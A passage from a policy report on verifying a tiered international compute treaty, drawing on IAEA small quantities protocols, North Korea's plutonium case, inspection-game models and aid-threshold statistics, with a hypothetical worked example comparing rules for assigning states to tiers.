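A compute treaty would therefore have to let serious doubts affect a state's tier before anyone resolves them. A provisional tier like the one for states that file nothing could also apply when inspectors have documented reasons to suspect that a state is hiding enough chips to cross a tier threshold. States would object that this makes them prove their innocence, and Russia's complaints about politicised inspections suggest that the arguments could be bitter. To limit abuse, inspectors should have to estimate the size of the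 suspected stock and show a panel how they reached the figure. The OPCW's phrase "potentially large quantities", which was enough to keep Syria's file open, would be too vague to decide a tier.

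## Nuclear safeguards for states declaring small quantities

More than half of the states under nuclear safeguards face only light checks because they declare little or no nuclear material. The nuclear tiers apply to whole states, as compute tiers would, while the chemical treaty's apply to factories. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the system. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, every state without nuclear weapons must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement that commits it to report its nuclear material and admit inspectors, who check that none of it goes into weapons.

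A state with very little nuclear material can add a "small quantities protocol" to its safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The protocol suspends much of that agreement. The original version, from 1974, left the IAEA with almost no way to check that a state still qualified. The agency's Board of Governors revised it in 2005, but some states still use the old text.

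### The limits

A state has to stay within all the limits in paragraph 37 of the IAEA's model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972).

| Material | Limit |
|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium, weighted and added together | 1 kg |
| Natural uranium, and depleted uranium above 0.5% enrichment | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium at or below 0.5% enrichment | 20 tonnes |
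| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

Enrichment is the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Plutonium counts at its full weight, and the weighting for enriched uranium depends on how close it is to weapons material:

counted weight = weight × enrichment (at 20 percent or more)

counted weight = weight × 5 × enrichment² (below 20 percent)

A state therefore reaches the limit with 1 kg of plutonium, about 1.1 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent, 5 kg enriched to 20 percent, or 80 kg enriched to 5 percent, roughly the level in power-station fuel. The 1 kg limit is well below the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA uses as its working figure for one bomb.

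The H100-equivalent is a cruder unit because it adjusts for a chip's speed but ignores how the chips are connected. For a large training run, 10,000 linked chips in one building are far more useful than the same number scattered across a country's universities. A compute treaty could give chips in large clusters a higher weight.

### What the 1974 protocol suspended

A state also had to have no nuclear material in a "facility", such as a reactor or a fuel plant. As long as it met both conditions, the protocol suspended most reporting and all inspections, according to UNIDIR's *Harmonizing the minimum nuclear non-proliferation commitments of States in the Middle East*, from the UN's disarmament research institute. The suspended duties and powers included:

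- the initial report on all nuclear material, which other states owe within 30 days of the end of the month in which their agreement takes effect;
- most later reports, such as those on changes in stock;
- checks that a facility matches the design the state has described;
- inspections of every kind.

The IAEA therefore had no initial inventory figure and no right to inspect. If a state acquired a second kilogram of plutonium, the agency would probably learn of it only from that state or from another government's intelligence service. Although the limits were precise, in practice each state decided whether it was below them.

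In February 2005, IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei called the small quantities protocol "a remaining weakness in the safeguards system," Arms Control Today reported. By September, 76 states had one in force and another 12 had signed one, according to the IAEA.

### The revision of 2005

The Board considered two remedies and chose to keep the protocol but tighten it. The new text, in the IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006), requires an initial report and restores the right to inspect. It also excludes any state that has a facility or has decided to build one. States can still combine their reports on material into one annual report, and many detailed procedures remain suspended.

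Under the revised text, a state must notify the IAEA before its material exceeds the limits and as soon as it decides to build a facility. The lighter rules apply only until either happens, and the protocol has no procedure for returning to them. This avoids a flaw in the ozone treaty, which let a country qualify for the lighter tier by cutting its consumption to just below the limit.

The Board could refuse to approve new protocols on the old terms, but it could not rewrite existing ones. Each safeguards agreement is a separate contract between the IAEA and a state, and both must agree to any amendment. On 30 June 2025, almost 20 years after the revision, 86 states had the new version and 13 still had the old one, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Five states had switched in the previous 12 months: Cyprus,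 Mongolia, Oman, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia.

The IAEA has since started pressing the remaining states in another way. Each year it publishes a conclusion on whether states' nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, and it no longer draws one for states with the old protocol. The IAEA reported that for 2024 it left out 15 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, all for this reason. The omission harms little beyond a state's reputation, but it stops the agency from vouching for something it has not checked. A compute treaty could avoid leaving some states on old rules by putting its reporting rules in a common annex that a large majority can amend for everyone.

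### Saudi Arabia changes tier

Saudi Arabia signed its small quantities protocol on 16 June 2005, three days after the Board began the meeting at which it discussed the protocol's weakness, and three months before the Board stopped offering the old version to new states. The old terms still applied to Saudi Arabia in September 2023, when its research reactor in Riyadh was nearly complete. A state can benefit from joining just before the rules change without breaking any of them, so a compute treaty should apply new rules to existing members as well.

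On 25 September 2023, Saudi Arabia's energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, told the IAEA's annual conference that the kingdom had decided to give up its small quantities protocol. It made the formal request in July 2024, and in September the minister said the change should take effect by the end of December, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The IAEA's report for the year to June 2025 lists the protocol as rescinded.

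Saudi Arabia chose to give up its small quantities protocol shortly before the protocol would have ended anyway. Al Arabiya's *Saudi Arabia says it plans tougher IAEA checks on its nuclear activities* (2023) explained that putting fuel into the reactor would end the protocol automatically, but according to VOA, the reactor had still not started up in September 2024.

Outside pressure probably affected the timing. The IAEA had been in talks with Riyadh for years, and its current head, Rafael Grossi, had publicly urged all states with the old protocol to amend or drop it. The Washington Institute's *Saudi Arabia Signals It Will Accept Stricter Nuclear Inspections* interpreted the announcement as a concession in negotiations over normal relations with Israel, though the minister himself spoke of following international best practice. But the kingdom gave up little, because the approaching start-up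 meant it could not keep the exemption for much longer.

Under the revised text, Saudi Arabia would have lost the exemption when it decided to build the reactor, years before any fuel arrived. The earlier trigger would also suit compute, because inspectors could prepare during construction.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea did not have a small quantities protocol. Its full safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and in May it declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. That was less than a tenth of the protocol's 1 kg limit, but a country with a reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium can make more, so a quantity limit also needs a rule about facilities.

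Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant at Yongbyon and took samples of its waste. The samples could be dated because one form of plutonium, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241 at a known rate, with half of it gone in about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then starts to build up again from zero. The ratio of the two therefore gives the time since separation:

years since separation ≈ 20.6 × ln(1 + americium-241 / plutonium-241)

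An americium-241 to plutonium-241 ratio of 0.05 means the plutonium was separated about one year earlier, and 0.10 means about two. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in one operation, every sample should have given the same date. Instead, the results pointed to several operations between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also had a different mix of isotopes from the plutonium that North Korea had presented, so there had to be more plutonium or more waste somewhere.

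The samples proved that the declared history was false but could not show whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing. To find out, the IAEA asked in February 1993 to examine two sites. It believed, partly because of American satellite images, that they held undeclared waste. The model agreement allows such "special inspections" when a state's information is inadequate. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found it in breach and referred the case to the UN Security Council.

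That took 11 months from the declaration, whereas about seven years passed between the first doubts about Syria's chemical declaration and a sanction. The Board had laboratory results, which were firmer evidence than a list of unanswered questions. But the Board did not get the plutonium, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### Whether compute leaves such a record

North Korea could clean its equipment and hide its waste, but it could not change the rate at which plutonium decays. Computing has no known equivalent, and inspectors have no established method for determining from a used chip when it trained a model or how large the run was.

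Electricity records are harder to falsify than an operator's own logs, especially if a separate company keeps them, but they show too little about individual training runs. A run of 10^24 FLOP would use only about 0.6 percent of the annual electricity of a site with 10,000 H100s.

The trained model is better evidence. With the model, its training data and copies saved during training, inspectors could rerun parts of the training, but only for a run the developer has declared. A developer hiding a run would hand over none of this, and could copy the finished model abroad and wipe the disks within hours.

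A compute treaty would therefore have to create its own record while the chips are running. The IAEA already does something similar for nuclear material. In 2025 it maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). A compute treaty would need far more of both. With one seal per eight-chip server, 24,000 seals would cover about 192,000 chips, or 1 percent of the frontier chips in Epoch AI's count, and would not show what those chips had calculated.

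### Earning lighter inspection

According to NTI, an American non-profit, North Korea's false declaration and the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme led the IAEA to look for undeclared material as well. In May 1997 its Board approved a model for the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which a state declares more about its nuclear activities and gives inspectors wider access. The IAEA says it needs both this protocol and a comprehensive agreement to give credible assurance that a state has no undeclared material, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute noted that Saudi Arabia's minister did not mention an Additional Protocol when he announced the move to full safeguards.

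For a state with both agreements, the IAEA reviews all the information it has, including the state's reports, findings from IAEA inspections and outside information. If it finds no sign of diverted or undeclared material, it draws the "broader conclusion". It can then apply "integrated safeguards", which usually means fewer routine inspections. It drew this conclusion for 75 states for 2025 and was still evaluating another 63, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

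Under the broader conclusion, a state with dozens of reactors can earn lighter inspection by giving the agency more information. Unlike under the small quantities protocol, it gains nothing by reporting less material. A compute treaty could use the same incentive within its top tier. A country with a million chips would keep its heavy obligations, but inspectors would visit less often if it gave them continuous data and access to undeclared buildings.

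The conclusion lasts only a year, and a state loses it without a vote if the agency cannot draw it again. The United Arab Emirates received it for the fourth year running in the report for 2025 (Rasheed, 2026, *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*).

The IAEA can withhold the broader conclusion from a state that has done nothing wrong. It did so again with Ukraine for 2025, because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some of its declared material. The agency found no sign of a weapons risk and still drew the narrower conclusion about declared material. Lighter inspection depends on what the agency knows, so a state's good intentions can't make up for a missing measurement, though the result seems harsh on Ukraine. For Iran, the agency could not draw even a narrower conclusion about material previously declared at several facilities,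 which the European Union blamed on Iran's lack of cooperation.

### The objection to judging whole states

Anyone with the figures can check whether a state has more than 1 kg of plutonium, but people outside the IAEA can't check in the same way whether its staff were right to find "no indication" of hidden material. Two states with similar reactors may receive different numbers of inspections, and the state that receives more may suspect that the staff relied on a rival's intelligence or favoured an ally. In 2013 member states asked the agency to explain how it planned safeguards for each state as a whole, and it replied at length in its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014).

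The IAEA defends its approach by saying that it applies one method to every state. Its staff list the routes by which a state could obtain weapons material and estimate how long each would take. They class a route as near term if it takes two years or less, medium term if it takes up to five years, and long term beyond that. Shorter routes and more sensitive materials get more inspection. The estimates use standard times for a model secret plant, which specialists from the European Commission and 13 countries, including Russia and the United States, helped to define. A committee and several levels of management review each plan. The agency says that this lets it "differentiate between States without discrimination".

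By mid-2025 the IAEA had used the latest version of the method for 45 states with the broader conclusion. For almost all of them, the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell.

This answers the charge of favouritism well, but the charge of secrecy less well. The IAEA started work on the latest version in 2019 to make its plans more consistent, which suggests that earlier plans were less so. The detailed instructions are internal, and the model agreement forbids the agency to publish most of what it learns about a state. A government can discuss its own plan with the staff but can't compare it with another state's. An independent panel with access to all the plans could make that comparison without publishing them.

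For small quantities, the IAEA uses a published number to determine which rules apply and expert judgement to determine how often inspectors visit. That division would also be the safer one for compute, but the treaty would have to measure its time bands in days or weeks. A few dozen H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in two years, so under the existing bands almost any state with a small cluster would fall into the near-term class.

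## From declared figure to tier: a worked example

Suppose an AI treaty has two tiers, and the upper one starts at 1,000,000 H100-equivalents. States in the upper tier admit inspectors and give notice of large training runs, while states in the lower tier only file a quarterly form. One state, Norland, holds 1,080,000 H100-equivalents but declares 960,000, which is 11 percent too low and keeps it in the lower tier. Another, Estmark, holds 920,000 and declares all of it. The states, their figures, and the treaty's rules and penalties are all hypothetical.

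### Whether underreporting pays

Mathematicians treat a choice like Norland's as an inspection game. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, describe this as a model of an inspector who checks compliance with a legal obligation and a party that may have an interest in violating it. The simplest version needs only three quantities. B is what Norland gains by staying in the lower tier, F is the penalty for a false declaration, and p is the chance that the treaty body detects it. Detection also moves Norland to the upper tier, so it loses the gain and pays the penalty:

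expected gain from underreporting = (1 − p) × B − p × F

Underreporting has a positive expected value when the chance of detection, p, is below B / (B + F), where B is the gain if undetected and F is the penalty if caught. This threshold is 50 percent if the penalty equals the gain, and 20 percent if the penalty is four times the gain.

Suppose the lower tier is worth $500 million to Norland and the chance of detection is 30 percent. On average, underreporting gains Norland $200 million if the penalty is $500 million and loses it $250 million if the penalty is $2 billion. Real treaty penalties have tended to be small, such as Syria's loss of its voting rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. When the penalty F is close to zero, underreporting is profitable on average unless detection is almost certain.

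The formula assumes that inspectors detect cheating early enough to take away the gain. *Timely inspection and deterrence* adds a "critical time", the longest that illegal activity can go undetected without defeating the agreement's purpose. For compute, that could be a few weeks. Norland's 120,000 undeclared chips, at 16-bit precision and 50 percent utilisation, would finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 20 days. After that, Norland keeps the model, and so the gain B, even if inspectors find the chips. Underreporting is then worthwhile when p is below B / F. A penalty equal to the gain would deter Norland only if detection were certain, and a penalty of four times the gain would need a 25 percent chance of detection instead of 20 percent.

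States just above the line are the most tempted to under-declare. Norland has to hide slightly more than 80,000 H100-equivalents to stay in the lower tier, whereas a state with 3 million would have to hide 2 million. The lie also gets harder to keep up as a state's stock grows. If Norland's stock doubles in a year, it will have to hide more than half of its 2,160,000 H100-equivalents to stay below the line, so a false declaration mostly delays its move to the higher tier.

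The model leaves out three things, one of which is reputation. A government that buys its chips from allies could lose far more from exposure than from any penalty under the treaty, while a government already under sanctions might lose nothing.

The model also assumes that Norland is a single actor that knows its own total. Its ministry might have filed 960,000 in good faith because a cloud company left out 120,000 chips. *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2015) compared official statistics in several African countries with independent household surveys and found that governments were sometimes deceived themselves. Official school enrolment drifted away from the survey figures after schools began receiving a grant for each pupil. A fine on Norland would not deter the company unless Norland had a law that passed the cost on to it.

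Some states would rather report too much. Sandefur and Glassman also found that governments exaggerated vaccination rates to a donor that paid for each reported improvement. A state might overstate its chip count for prestige, for a seat on the treaty's council, or because a later cap would be a percentage of its first declaration, as with the ozone treaty's HFC baselines.

### Evidence from an aid cut-off

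No state has ever been placed in a tier based on its compute, but the World Bank has used a national income figure in much the same way since 1987. Its International Development Association (IDA) gives grants and cheap loans to poor countries, and a country's eligibility depends partly on whether its gross national income (GNI) per person is below a threshold. The threshold was $580 at first and had risen with inflation to $1,175 by 2010. The income figure comes from national accounts that governments compile themselves, so a country near the threshold has a reason to understate its income slightly.

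The reward for staying below the line can be large. *The Effect of Aid on Growth* (Galiani, Knack and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 countries that crossed it between 1987 and 2010. It estimated that total aid as a share of national income fell by 59 percent, because other donors cut their aid too. Aid averaged about 9 percent of national income at the time of crossing, so the loss would be roughly 5 percent of national income. But that estimate depends heavily on statistical controls, and the unadjusted average fell only from 8.5 to 7.4 percent of national income.

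Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017), in *Does it pay to be poor?*, tested whether governments respond to this reward. If some governments shade their figures, there should be too many countries just below the line and too few just above it, instead of a smooth change across it. Kerner and colleagues looked separately at countries that depended heavily on aid, since those had the most to lose. They used both the lightly revised figures in old printed editions of the *World Bank Atlas* and the heavily revised figures that the Bank now offers for download.

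Kerner, Jerven and Beatty found a pattern in the early figures consistent with underreporting among aid-dependent countries and no others, as the incentive model predicts. But the result was somewhat sensitive to leaving out individual countries, and in an earlier version of their paper, *Are Development Statistics Manipulable?* (2014), they called their findings "more suggestive than definitive". The pattern did not appear in the revised figures.

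World Bank economists Knack, Xu and Zou (2014) had looked for the same bunching in *Interactions Among Donors' Aid Allocations* and found none. They used the Bank's downloadable data, in which Kerner and colleagues also found none, so the two papers disagree less than it first appears. But the case for underreporting rests on one set of early figures and a fairly small group of countries.

I would still take the early figures seriously for a treaty, because officials must decide with the numbers they have. A revision that arrives years later corrects the historical record only after the aid has gone out.

 

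A test for bunching would also be of little use to the treaty body itself. It needs many countries observed over many years, and perhaps five states would ever be close to a line at 1,000,000 H100-equivalents. It also shows only that some countries probably shaded their figures, not which ones.

A country normally leaves the World Bank scheme only after three consecutive years above the threshold, according to *The double edged effects of IDA aid on conflict and governance* (2025), a brief from LISER, a Luxembourg research institute. The delay prevents a single unusual year from removing a country. Chip stocks grow too quickly for a compute treaty to use the same approach.

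There is better evidence that governments overstate. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez 2022) compares reported economic growth with satellite records of night-time light and estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so a true rate of 2 percent would be reported as 2.7 percent. An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez 2017), has a result that bears directly on tiers. Among countries that began below the IDA line, the exaggeration appeared only after they had crossed it and no longer qualified for aid. Most governments want to look rich, but apparently less so while a higher reported income could end their aid.

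The draft also found exaggeration in investment and government spending, where the government is the main source of data, but not in exports, imports or private consumption, which trading partners or household surveys can partly verify. This is encouraging for imported chips, because the seller has a record of them. But the exaggeration remained after the data were revised, so revision can't be relied on to remove a bias.

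A government can report a convenient figure without inventing it. In *Many shades of wrong*, Aragão and Linsi (2022) examined disputes over Greek deficits, Argentine inflation and Brazilian public finances, partly by interviewing people involved. They found that governments rarely published numbers their statisticians knew were plainly false. More often, governments made a convenient guess when the true figure was unknown, switched to a more flattering method, or arranged their affairs so that a correct calculation gave a better result.

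Norland could reach its declared figure of 960,000 mostly without concealing chips. Suppose it leaves out 50,000 H100-equivalents still in warehouses, on the grounds that it "holds" only installed chips, and removes another 40,000 by choosing a favourable numerical precision for older chips. It conceals only the last 30,000. Even if it had concealed nothing, it would have declared 990,000 and stayed in the lower tier, so a tighter definition of the unit would help more here than another team of inspectors.

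### Honest error near the line

Suppose the treaty body makes its own estimates from shipping records, power contracts and satellite images. They follow a bell curve around the true value, with a standard deviation of 10 percent of that value. For Norland this is 108,000 H100-equivalents. The line is 80,000 below Norland's true stock, or 0.74 standard deviations, so an estimate puts Norland below the line about 23 percent of the time. Estmark's standard deviation is 92,000, and the line is 0.87 standard deviations above its true stock, so an estimate puts Estmark above the line about 19 percent of the time.

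| Standard deviation (hypothetical) | Norland placed too low | Estmark placed too high |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 33% |
| 10% | 23% | 19% |
| 5% | 7% | 4% |

Reducing the error from 10 to 5 percent takes four independent estimates of equal quality instead of one, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of estimates.

Even so, the table is optimistic because it assumes that the estimates are right on average. Outsiders are most likely to miss the same chips that Norland hides from its declaration. If the estimates miss 100,000 of these chips on average, they centre on 980,000, and with the same spread Norland ends up in the lower tier about 57 percent of the time. Averaging more estimates would then make this error more likely, because the average would tend to fall closer to 980,000, which is below the threshold.

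The age of a figure can matter more than either problem. If holdings double every year, a figure nine months old is only about 59 percent of the present stock. At that rate, Norland would have held 642,000 H100-equivalents nine months ago. Its false figure of 960,000 would have been true about two months ago, so unless the treaty fixes the exact day of the count, no one can tell Norland's lie from an honest count that is two months old.

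Growth also corrects some mistakes. Estmark would reach 1,000,000 in about 44 days, so placing it too high would start its heavier duties only about six weeks early. Norland would hold about 1,280,000 one quarter later, and an unbiased estimate with the same 10 percent error would then fall below 1,000,000 only 1 or 2 percent of the time. If growth slowed, a country could stay in the wrong tier for years.

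### Four rules for the same figures

To turn these figures into a tier, the treaty could accept the declaration, substitute a reviewer's figure, or let a reviewer's finding trigger a vote. It could also use a one-way rule, under which a declaration moves a state up at once, but a state must pass a review to move down or stay just below the threshold.

The comparison below uses the 10 percent estimate for the adjustment and voting rules. It assumes that review takes nine months, that a vote takes six more, and that members approve 60 percent of proposed moves to the upper tier. Under the one-way rule, reviewers spend 60 days on each state near the line and reduce the error to 5 percent.

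| Rule (all values hypothetical) | Time to a decision | Norland too low | Estmark too high | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Same day | 100% | 0% | Nobody |
| Adjustment | 9 months | 23% | 19% | A state that refuses access |
| Vote | 15 months | 54% | 12% | A minority of members |
| One-way | Same day to move up, otherwise 60 days | 7% | 4% | A state that refuses access |

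Most states are not in Norland's position, where accepting the declaration looks foolish. Reviewing a country that has 5,000 chips, or one that has 5 million and declares them, would cost money and change nothing. Accepting declarations is also the only rule that never puts an honest, accurate state in the wrong tier. Its weakness is that nobody can appeal against Norland's figure. Under a correction rule like the ozone treaty's Decision VI/5, Norland could even admit the true figure later and keep what it had gained.

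The adjustment rule works best when states make honest mistakes and everyone agrees on the method. Norland could appeal to a panel, but to win it would have to produce the purchase records that the reviewers originally wanted. The rule is also slow. Kyoto's reviews took almost ten months from a state's filing to its final comments, and after nine months Norland would hold about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Biasing the estimate against the state, as Kyoto's conservativeness factors did, can place honest states too high. A 6 percent markup on the estimate would cut the chance of placing Norland in too low a tier to 10 percent, but it would place Estmark, which is honest, in too high a tier 40 percent of the time.

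Reviewers could avoid some of this trade-off by requiring less evidence to move a state up a tier than to punish it. Suppose they move Norland up whenever their estimate is above the line, but charge it with a false declaration only if the estimate exceeds 1,152,000, which is 20 percent above the declared figure. A state that truly held the declared 960,000 would face that charge about 2 percent of the time. Norland would keep its gain 23 percent of the time and incur the penalty 25 percent of the time, so a penalty of about nine-tenths of the gain would deter it. If reviewers needed the stronger evidence for both steps, the penalty would have to be about three times the gain.

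Voting does worst on Norland because the case against it needs support from both the estimate and the members' votes. The chance that Norland loses its gain falls from 77 to 46 percent, below the 50 percent needed for deterrence when the penalty equals the gain. If 45 members voted and a two-thirds majority were required, 16 could block the case, and under a consensus rule a single ally could.

A vote is still defensible, because members could allow for circumstances that a formula can't. Ukraine, for example, lost the nuclear agency's broader conclusion through no fault of its own when war kept inspectors out. And if the upper tier means that other governments stop selling chips to Norland, they may do so more willingly after taking part in the decision. The treaty could keep the debate but borrow the chemical treaty's voting rule for challenge inspections, so that a finding stands unless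 three-quarters of members vote against it. Norland would then need 34 of the 45 votes to overturn a finding, and its hearing before the vote would serve as the appeal.

Few states overstate their chip holdings when the upper tier brings only burdens, so a declaration above the line needs little checking. The one-way rule relies on this. If the review zone runs from 800,000 to 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, Norland's declared 960,000 triggers a review automatically. To avoid a review, Norland would have to hide more than 280,000 H100-equivalents, rather than the 80,000 or so it would need to hide to get below the line if there were no zone. The larger gap is easier to find in shipping records.

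Much of its advantage in the table comes from the smaller error, which is possible because reviewers look closely at only a few states. The adjustment rule could achieve the same error, but it could not include the immediate move up, which saves nine months for every state that honestly reports a figure above the line.

Estmark has the strongest complaint against the one-way rule. It declared its holdings truthfully but still faces a review, and by the end of the 60 days it would hold about 1,030,000 H100-equivalents and have to move up a tier at its next declaration. A state that had really sold its chips would also carry the heavier duties until reviewers confirmed the sale. Both states could appeal to a panel, but their current tiers would stay in force during the appeal.

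Norland could still try to stall. The treaty would need a default under which a state that refuses access moves up on day 60, but stays in its current tier if the reviewers cause the delay. The treaty body might give a country with a weak ministry more time and some help if it agreed that the country needed them. If the upper tier came with a council seat or easier access to chips, some states would overstate their holdings to get in, so upward moves would need a review too.

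### How long real cases took

The 60-day review period is the most doubtful figure in the example, because no comparable treaty process has worked that fast. Greece's suspension and North Korea's referral to the Security Council each took about a year, even though reviewers had direct access to the country and a small standing body could act without the full membership.

| Case | What the state declared | Who checked it | What a bad finding changed | How long it took |
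|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone limit, Bahrain | CFC and halon consumption per person | Treaty staff, using the state's own data | Loss of the ten-year delay and a bill for contributions, until new data reversed both | 9 months from new data to reclassification |
| CFC-11, China | Almost no production | Independent scientists and campaigners | Factory inspections, but no change in treaty status | About 5 years from the rise in emissions to publication |
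| Kyoto Protocol, Greece | Yearly greenhouse-gas inventory | Expert review team, then the enforcement branch | Suspension from emissions trading for 7 months | 12 months from visit to suspension |
| Paris Agreement | Emissions and progress towards a self-chosen target | Expert reviewers who cannot replace figures | Recommendations, with no change in obligations | Up to 12 months for a review |
| Chemical industry | Sites, chemicals and quantities | International inspectors at a sample of sites | Requests for more information or a corrected declaration | About 32 years between visits to an average plant in the largest class |
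| Chemical weapons, Syria | Weapons, stocks and production sites | A dedicated assessment team | Loss of votes and offices | About 7 years from first doubts to suspension |
| Nuclear safeguards, North Korea | About 90 grams of plutonium | Inspectors with laboratory samples | Referral to the UN Security Council | 11 months from declaration to referral |
| Small quantities protocol, 1974 text | Nuclear material below set limits | Almost nobody, because the protocol suspended inspections | No yearly conclusion from the agency about the state | 13 states still on the old text almost 20 years after its revision |
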